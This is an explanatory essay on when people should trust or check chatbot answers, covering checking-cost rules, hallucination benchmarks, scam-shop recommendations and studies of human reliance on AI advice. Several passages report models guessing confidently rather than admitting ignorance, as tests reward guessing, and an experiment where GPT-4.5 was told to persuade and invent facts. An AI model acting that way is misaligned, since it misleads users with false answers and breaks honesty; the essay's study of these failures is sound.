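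What counts as her mistake therefore depends on what she could have known. Suppose ten of the disagreements are about her own street, and she is right on eight of those. The chatbot is right on 28 of the other 30. If she trusts herself about the street and the chatbot about everything else, she scores 86. The table shows what she loses in each situation by following a random 75% and scoring 75:

| What Anna can tell about the disagreements | Best possible score | Best score when following 75% | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
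|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 75 | 5 points | 0 points |
| Which ones are about her street | 86 | 86 | 0 points | 11 points |
| Who is right in each one | 90 | 90 | 0 points | 15 points |

If she can tell nothing, always following the chatbot is rational, and knowing its overall accuracy would be enough to correct her. If she can tell which questions are about her street, she already follows the chatbot often enough and needs to choose her cases better. (Guo and colleagues express the losses as fractions of the gap between baseline and benchmark. That doesn't work when she can tell nothing, because the gap is then zero.)

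The street is a useful clue even though it doesn't prove any answer right. This matters for Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help people decide only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) replies that an explanation can also help if it is correlated with the truth.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to earlier experiments. In one, people answered law-school entrance questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers had suspected over-reliance. People followed the AI slightly too often, but this hurt their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the participants' opinions.

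The method works only when there is a known right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may not have one. The method also requires people to have an answer of their own. Anna often asks a chatbot because she has none, so there is no disagreement to measure. She then has to decide whether to check the chatbot's answer before using it.

### When is an answer worth checking?

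Suppose a chatbot tells Anna that she can put up a marquee in her street without a permit. If the chatbot is wrong, she will lose a £200 deposit. She can phone the council to check, which takes time she values at £5. The call would reveal a mistake only 80% of the time, because the person who answers may not know the rule.

Let *e* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *C* the cost of checking. Without a check, Anna can expect to lose *e* × *L*. With a check, she pays *C* and still loses *L* if the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so her expected cost is *C* + *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is cheaper when

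*e* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

If 5% of such answers are wrong, the call saves her an average of 5% × 80% × £200 = £8 and costs £5, so she should phone. If only 2% are wrong, it saves £3.20 and she shouldn't. The break-even error rate is *C* / (*d* × *L*), or about 3.1%.

A more thorough check is worth its extra cost only if the extra errors it finds would have cost more. If written confirmation from the council would raise the chance of finding a mistake from 80% to 95%, it would save Anna a further £1.50 on average at an error rate of 5%. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the same kind of rule for chains of AI agents that pass work to each other. It adds that checking a step's input can't prevent a new mistake in that step. For example, Anna could check every receipt before the chatbot adds them up and still get a wrong total.

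A quick check can also show whether a more thorough one is needed. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that the best policy has two thresholds. Users accept an answer if it does very well on the quick check, reject it if it does very badly, and do the thorough check only if it falls in between. How many thorough checks they can skip depends on how well the quick check separates right answers from wrong ones.

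Some answers are much easier to check than to find. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI says that a maze has a way out and highlights the path, which a person can check in seconds. If the AI says there is no way out, the person may have to search the whole maze. When checking takes that much work, Anna may be better off without the chatbot. According to *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of long-term users, a tool saves time only if prompting, verifying and repairing together take less time than the old way of working.

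### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that a check never makes Anna reject a right answer. Suppose the council wrongly tells her she needs a permit in 5% of the cases where she doesn't, and each mistake costs her £100 in fees and delay. At a 5% error rate, these false alarms cost an average of £4.75 per call. The benefit of phoning falls from £8 to £3.25, which is less than the £5 cost of the call.

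A check is also worth little if it is likely to repeat the original error. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a checker that is wrong in 2% of ordinary cases but in up to 100% of cases where it shares the other models' failure. If Anna asks the same chatbot "Are you sure?", or finds a website that copied the same outdated rule, *d* may be close to zero in the cases where she needs it to be high.

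There is also no point in a check that couldn't change the decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested how well AI models, rather than people, decide when to check a partner's work. In one scenario, six of seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. In 17 of the 74 scenarios, neither available test would have reduced later losses.

The rule can also leave out harm to other people and what Anna may learn by checking. If the chatbot says a cake is free of nuts, a mistake could hurt a guest with an allergy, and Anna can't weigh that harm against £5 of her own time as she could a deposit. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) predicts that people who check a model's claims will later judge similar claims better without help, though this still needs testing.

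The most serious difficulty is that Anna usually doesn't know *e*. For very large or very small losses, she doesn't need to. If a mistake would cost £20,000, the £5 call is worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.03%. If it would cost £2, the call isn't worthwhile even if the answer is certain to be wrong. But with £200 at stake, her decision depends on whether the error rate is nearer 2% or 5%.

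People often judge an answer by whether it seems odd. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) was more likely to check an answer if a mistake would matter more, if they knew too little to judge it, or if it seemed illogical. These are sensible reasons to check, but a wrong answer can sound plausible.

Learning a model's error rate from experience is also slow. If Anna checks 20 answers and finds them all correct, she has learned little about whether the error rate is 2% or 5%, because that result would happen 67% of the time at the lower rate and 36% of the time at the higher one. She would need about 95 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below her break-even point of 3.1%. Those answers would all have to be about similar questions and come from the same version of the model, and her checks would have to catch every error.

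## How often are current models wrong, and where?

Anna can't look up the error rate for her question about the marquee, because a chatbot has more than one. Results from late 2026 depend on the subject, whether the model can search the web, and what the testers count as an error. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's September launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that the page first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% about three hours later. That month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis put the model's rate at 51%, but it was counting something different, and its figure is easy to misread.

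### Guessing and declining

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the firm's test of factual recall, which began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A model can answer correctly, answer falsely, give a partial answer or decline. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as

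incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those to which it gave a false answer.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

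Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first gives false answers to 59% of the other 40, or about 23.6, so about 28% of all the answers it gives are false. The second gives false answers to 4% of the other 40, or about 1.6, so about 2.6% of its answers are false. (This treats partial answers as no answer.) Anna's call to the council was worth making if more than about 3.1% of such answers were wrong. If her question were typical of this test, she should phone after an answer from the first model but not the second.

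Real models also differ in how much they know. The table shows results per 100 questions, calculated from the published figures. The net score is correct answers minus false ones.

| Model | Correct | False | Partial or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |

(The second row doesn't add up to 100 because of rounding.)

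Fable 5.2 has the best net score of any model, yet it gave false answers to more than half of the 21 questions it didn't get right. It gave fewer false answers than Opus 5.5 mainly because it got more questions right. Argon gave the fewest false answers but left half the questions without a full answer. Anna would have to look elsewhere for those answers, but she would at least know that she needed to.

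The questions are hard, so false answers are probably much rarer in everyday use. A model's rate can also change with the version of the test. On the previous version, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) measured a rate of 15% for Argon, nearly four times its current one, while GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed. Models have clearly improved, though. The best net score was 13 when the test appeared in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It is now 67, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

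### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false answers to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. The paper proves that a well-trained model would produce some errors at this stage even if the text contained none.

The proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Take a set of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half random errors. Sort them by calling a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. A model that imitates the text well and almost never writes errors would also sort these statements well. Where the sorting goes badly, the writing must therefore go badly too:

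error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V*/*E* is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, *δ*, is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cutoff and how often they appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps this difference small.

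Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a person's name gives no clue to their birthday, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

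None of this makes false answers inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would imitate the training text poorly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger result by Xu and colleagues, who proved, under their own definition of hallucination, that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. But the proof doesn't establish how often models hallucinate on the questions people ask, and Argon's low rate suggests that training can greatly reduce guessing.

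The second stage should teach models to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. They typically give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. If tests deducted points for wrong answers, Horvitz's rule for when a program should act would apply to guessing too. With a penalty of one point, as in the net score above, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A larger penalty would raise that threshold.

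The scoring method can change which model looks better. On the older version of AA-Omniscience, GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of questions correctly and Argon 50%, but their net scores were almost equal, at 43 and 42. A company that wants to lead on accuracy has little reason to train its model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main tests to stop penalizing that answer, because a few separate hallucination tests won't outweigh all the others. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, but the company's latest model guesses more than its predecessor did (59% compared with 50% on the current version of AA-Omniscience).

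Human ratings during training may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers. A plausible invented answer can then earn a higher rating than one that admits doubt.

### How much a model's confidence is worth

Guessing would do less harm if models marked their guesses, and there is some evidence that they could. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, however, describes models as systematically overestimating their chance of being right. These findings can both be true, because it is easier to assign sensible probabilities to a list of options than to answers to an open question, and training on human ratings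 may make a model sound surer without giving it more knowledge.

AA-Omniscience shows how often a model is right when it chooses to answer. Going by the table above, about 96% of the answers Argon chose to give in full were correct, compared with 87% for Fable 5.2 and 79% for Opus 5.5. Someone used to trusting one model whenever it answers could be badly misled by another. The benchmark doesn't collect confidence percentages from models, so Anna can't use it to check whether "90% sure" means right nine times in ten.

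The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools in 2025 and found that the paid versions were more likely than the free ones to give confident wrong answers, according to *AI search engines are mostly wrong*.

### Shopping with web search

Web search helps a model with facts it didn't learn in training, but also exposes it to false and fraudulent pages. In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy the products of 151 brands. It checked their answers for links to shops that impersonated a brand or appeared to sell counterfeits, and to abandoned web addresses that a fraudster could take over.

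Links to risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Of all the answers with such a link, 57% recommended the site, 34% gave it without comment and 9% advised against it. About 9% of the 6,795 answers contained a risky link, so roughly one answer in 20 recommended a risky shop.

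The risk was higher for small brands and for questions about regional shops or international delivery, where 16% of answers contained a risky link. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case in which Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. It also reports that the overall share of answers with a risky link fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month, so the figures may already be out of date. Podqi, which sells protection, wrote the questions itself, and its test doesn't show how many shoppers followed the links or lost money.

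The security company Netcraft asked four chatbots about the login pages of large banks and shops and found a lower rate, with malicious links in 1.7% of the answers (*Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*). These pages are probably easier to identify than a small brand's regional shop, and Netcraft counted only malicious links.

A much more alarming figure comes from Product.ai, a startup that checks claims about products. It put 220 shopping questions to free and paid versions of four chatbots, five times each, and 86% of the questions produced a repeatable factual conflict (The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026)). The share of wrong answers could be far lower. If each of the eight versions independently made a repeatable mistake on 22% of questions, at least one would be wrong on 86% of them. The finding still gives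 Anna a reason to check the shop's own page when two chatbots give different prices for the same tent.

### News

For the most recent news test, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did surprisingly well, but that people may need to be more careful with the AI summaries above search results, depending on the product.

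Earlier results were much worse, though they came from older models and different tasks. The eight tools the Tow Center tested gave wrong answers to more than 60% of questions that asked them to identify a news article and its source, ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of cases, as Voronoi notes. A chatbot can correctly reject well-known propaganda and still attach the wrong link to an article, so the NPR result doesn't mean the citation problem is gone.

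### Mathematics and code

Some of the strongest results are in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems. Yet the same model guessed on half the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. A model can work out and check the answer to a math problem from the problem itself, but it can't work out an obscure date by reasoning.

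Programming falls in between. On FrontierCode, which tests whether the people in charge of a real software project would accept a model's changes, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56% and Gemini 4 Carbon 51% in October. The tasks are difficult, and code has to do more than run to pass. An update can also make a model worse at some tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' general index but 14 points lower on a test of questions about code, where it was more likely to leave out key facts.

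How hard a task seems to people is a poor guide to how well a model will do it. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that the larger models of the time still failed at some tasks people find easy, and often gave plausible wrong answers where earlier models had avoided the question. Those models are now several generations old, but a similar problem may persist. The evidence here is one blogger's judgement rather than a measured error rate: Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

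### Errors that users can't see

If a chatbot writes a program for Anna's ticket sales and the program crashes, she knows at once that something is wrong. But if the chatbot explains how the program handles refunds and leaves out an exception, as GPT-6.2 Sol might, she has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The omission could do her more harm than the crash, even if omissions are rarer.

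False assumptions in the question are especially easy to miss. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an Isa, a tax-free British savings account, when the allowance was actually £20,000. ChatGPT gave investment advice without correcting the figure, and someone who believed the figure would have seen nothing wrong with the answer.

A link can also make an error harder to spot. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found fake shops in ChatGPT's results, including copies of the websites of retailers that had closed. A shopper who clicks the link to check the answer finds the right name, logo and products, so the false answer seems correct. To catch this, Anna has to find out independently whether the retailer is still in business and what its web address is. For the savings question, she could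 ask "What is this year's Isa allowance?" before asking how to invest it, and compare the answer with the government's website.

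## Do people rely on the right answers?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people noticed a chatbot kept giving them wrong answers, and stopped following it, only when someone told them the right answers. In other experiments, people made the opposite mistake and ignored good advice from models that did better alone than the people did.

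### An adviser that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One question asked whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size on day 5 or day 9. (It does so on day 9.)

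Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to defend, asked it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. Depending on the participant's group, it defended the right answer on all of the first four questions, on half of them or on none. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched answers.

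In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong about it. Half the students had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation. The table shows how many gave up their own right answer:

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the right answers | Students who didn't |
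|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Never right | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, the students followed an adviser with a good record far more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no significant difference, and even a model that had been wrong every time persuaded 48% of them to give up an answer they had been about 95% sure of.

The 67% also ended up with a wrong answer. Their adviser had been right four times, twice correcting a mistake they had felt sure about, so trusting it again was sensible. The students had learned from the feedback how good the adviser was overall, but not which of its answers to doubt.

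People were much easier to persuade when they were unsure. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was among those each student had felt least confident about, and the adviser's answer to it was right about half the time. With feedback, 95% followed the adviser that had always been right and 61% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

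The students who got feedback rated the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most still followed its advice. Even students without feedback noticed some errors. In the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, it persuaded 81% of them when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But rejecting one claim didn't make them more careful with the next.

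Right answers were more persuasive than wrong ones only for people who already felt confident. Across all four experiments, models defending a right answer had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over models defending a wrong one among people who were 90% sure of their own answer, and about one point among people who were 50% sure. This offers Anna little protection, since she mostly asks about things she is unsure of. Confidence is also an unreliable guide, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

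### What the persuasion experiments leave open

GPT-4.5 was told to persuade, so these figures don't show how often people accept a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. A chatbot that isn't defending an assigned answer may argue less hard or back down when the user objects. But Jones and colleagues point out that it might be more convincing when it makes a mistake it wasn't told to defend. The model is also out of date, and nobody paid the students for being right. Each student had only five short conversations in one session, while real users may learn about a chatbot over months.

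The third experiment also suggests that the arguments mattered a lot. Some students had no conversation and saw just a line stating which answer was correct, without reasons. Without feedback, only 19% of them switched answers after a good record and 16% after a bad one.

The fourth experiment used the newer GPT-5 and adults recruited online. Some got advice from the model and others from another participant, who had the same instructions to persuade. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, 83% switched to GPT-5's answer and 50% to the human's, so people trusted the model before they had evidence that it was accurate. On the last question, 90% followed GPT-5 if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the adviser's past accuracy made no significant difference (51% and 45%).

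One reason may be that the human advisers often explained right answers badly. When defending a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Participants learned afterwards that the human adviser had been right, but they had also heard the explanation.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

Jones and colleagues required an answer to every question, but in real life Anna can decide she doesn't know enough to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this choice with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any of them unanswered.

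The researchers chose questions about details that websites rarely mention, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 6%. In a repeat that used the model's stored answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

Later experiments added money. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". These are the results of the third study, which reminded them of the payments before every question:

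| Condition | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% |

Across the studies without payment, people with AI gave about a third as many correct answers as people without it (9.2% compared with 27.5%). The AI must have led people to answer some questions wrong that they would have got right on their own, because filling gaps in their knowledge could not have lowered the number they got right. In the one study that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, people's confidence averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

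Payment made people more careful with AI. In the third study, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often and got more answers right. But based on the table's figures, they would still have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

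In the last study, the model's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, like an AI summary above search results. When they weren't paid, people declined to answer 35% of the questions if they saw no AI answer and 1% if they saw one. So the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to consult a model.

These experiments measure how readily people defer to a model, not whether AI does them more good than harm. Because the advice was almost always wrong, following it could only look like a mistake. Participants also didn't know which model they were using, so someone whose usual chatbot gets most questions right had some reason to expect the same here. Several newer models did answer many of the film questions correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues haven't tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right. If people do, their answers would often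 improve.

### Where medical advice gets lost

A model's knowledge helps users only if it reaches them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of a patient with everyday symptoms. Participants decided what kind of care the patient needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their decision. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

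Given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

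The researchers could trace where the relevant conditions disappeared:

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full description | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| Model's messages to the participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | less than 34.5% |

Much of the first loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those, the user supplied more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model away from other explanations.

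The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so their choices were barely better than the model's full list. About two thirds of the suggestions were irrelevant and nothing clearly marked the relevant ones, so distrust of good advice doesn't fully explain the loss. Participants' shorter lists also lowered their chance of success, because an answer needed only one relevant condition to count as correct.

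Doctors usually prevent the first loss by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper argues that most tests of medical models skip the interview by giving the models a complete case.

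Using a language model to simulate the participants didn't reveal the problem either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The trial took place in 2024, and today's models may ask better questions and make fewer errors. But better performance on complete descriptions won't necessarily help someone who leaves out the decisive symptom.

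### Good advice that people leave out

Jones and colleagues summarize two strands of earlier research on simpler computer advice, which found that people can rely on it too little or too much. Algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst and colleagues described in 2015, means relying on a computer less than would be rational. Algorithm appreciation, which Logg and colleagues described in 2019, means preferring a computer's advice to a person's, sometimes more than is justified. People's readiness to follow GPT-5 on the first question looks like algorithm appreciation.

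Doctors often seem inclined to distrust AI advice. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, although the AI alone outperformed them in both cases. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues as evidence that people discount correct advice from AI.

The most detailed evidence comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), since updated with newer models. In the study, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases that required a specialist's advice. They had only conventional resources for two cases, access to GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool they liked for the other two. Access to AI improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone.

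Some physicians hardly used GPT-5.4. Those who did use it averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case, and their plans often left out appropriate steps that it had suggested. Adding all of its suggestions would have made their plans better than both the ones they submitted and GPT-5.4's own, so the physicians and the model had each thought of useful steps that the other had missed.

They had good reason not to copy a model's plan without reading it. Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of the plans that AI produced alone could have caused severe harm. But more than 80% of the severe errors were missing steps, which people can't fix just by rejecting the model's suggestions.

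A physician may have left out a suggestion without rejecting it, because they read past it, thought it too obvious to write down, or considered it someone else's job. Many of the missing steps involved follow-up or advice to patients. The program that scored the plans was also strict about steps that a plan implied but didn't state. Some of the apparent under-reliance may therefore reflect how the physicians wrote their plans.

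### Teams of people and AI

The physicians' results fit a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary.

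The result depended on which partner was stronger. When people alone beat the AI, the team did better than either (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone beat people, the team did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one research project, which used the same screen design and an equally accurate AI, illustrate the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
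| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the review task, people made the final decision and scored four points below the AI, so for every 100 reviews they must have overruled about four more right answers than wrong ones. They still scored 14 points higher than when working alone. In the bird task, people corrected far more errors by the AI than they introduced themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI, though their analysis doesn't test this explanation.

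The losses occurred mainly in tasks where people chose between fixed options. Teams that created something, such as a text or picture, did slightly better than the stronger partner alone, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. The stronger partner is also a high standard to compare against, because in everyday life Anna may not know beforehand whether she or the chatbot is better at a task.

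Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found almost the same pattern in 420 papers. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples. Teams tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, but those experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways.

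A lack of feedback may explain some of the poor results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants found out the right answers. Teams with feedback scored slightly higher than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = 0.12), and teams without it scored slightly lower (*g* = −0.17). Neither figure clearly differs from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is tentative.

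Jones and colleagues varied feedback within an experiment, which none of the 74 papers did, so their evidence that feedback changes reliance is stronger. But they measured whether people followed the adviser, not whether a team could outperform its better member working alone.

### Chatbots on company websites

Suppose Anna asks the chatbot on a marquee company's website whether she can get her deposit back if it rains. She may trust its answer more than a general chatbot's because the company should know its own rules, or less because the company would rather keep her money. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found very few direct studies of how customers use such chatbots.

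Most of the reviewed studies used similar tasks, such as searching for products or answering quiz questions with a model. They usually recorded whether people followed a wrong answer, but seldom whether people had doubted or tried to check it. If Anna wrongly counts on getting her deposit back, she may never have questioned the answer, or she may have looked at the terms and misread them. A company would need to fix these two problems in different ways.

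Asking customers whether they liked the chatbot wouldn't show whether they rely on the right answers. In one experiment that the review describes, people chose cars with either an AI search tool or ordinary search. They found the AI tool more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

Many companies warn that their chatbot can make mistakes, but Blanchard and colleagues found only weak and mixed evidence that such general warnings change what people do. The same company may advertise its chatbot as reliable, which could cancel out the warning. No study in the review compared different subjects within one experiment, so it is unclear whether customers are, for example, more careful with refund rules than with opening hours.

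A warning may not protect the company either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. If a court near Anna took the same view, she might be able to claim back money she lost because of a wrong answer. She would still have to prove what the chatbot told her, so she should save the conversation. She should also check the written terms before she pays.

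### When each mistake is likely

An experiment's design partly determines which mistake it can find. People can't reject much good advice if nearly all of it is wrong, as in the film questions. If the AI is much better than they are, overruling it will usually hurt their results more than following it. None of these experiments can therefore show which mistake is more common in everyday use.

The studies suggest that people tend to follow wrong answers when they have no firm answer of their own, the model gives a firm one with convincing reasons, and nobody tells them afterwards whether it was right. Anna's question about a permit for her marquee fits this description. If the chatbot wrongly answers that she doesn't need one and no inspector comes, she may trust it even more next year.

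People tend to leave out good advice when they already have a plan and the model suggests additions to it. If Anna has organized the food for an annual party for ten years and asks a chatbot to review her list, it might suggest 12 changes, including labels for dishes that contain nuts. She could reasonably dismiss most of them but also overlook the labels. Her experience would help her recognize a silly suggestion, but it could also make her less willing to read all the suggestions.

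This explanation is tentative, because the physicians and the students differed in much more than whether they had a plan. An experiment could test it by giving the same people the same advice, sometimes before and sometimes after they had made their own plan.

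## How does a model's manner change belief in it?

A friendly tone can make people believe a chatbot's answer more, and training a model to sound friendlier may also change the answer itself. Studies of "warm" or "human-like" chatbots can be about either effect. Suppose Anna asks a chatbot whether she can serve cooked rice that was left out overnight. "No, throw it away" and "I know you worked hard on this, but please throw it away" give the same advice in different tones, while "You clearly know your kitchen, so go ahead" changes the advice.

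### Conversational style

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a chattier assistant makes false information more believable. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and got a false answer in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. In one answer, the assistant claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the false information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational.

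The proposed explanation is that people usually think of machines as mechanical and unable to exercise judgment or detect emotions. A conversational answer makes this belief less likely to come to mind, so people trust the answer more. But an assistant's conversational skill is not evidence that what it says about curing cancer is true.

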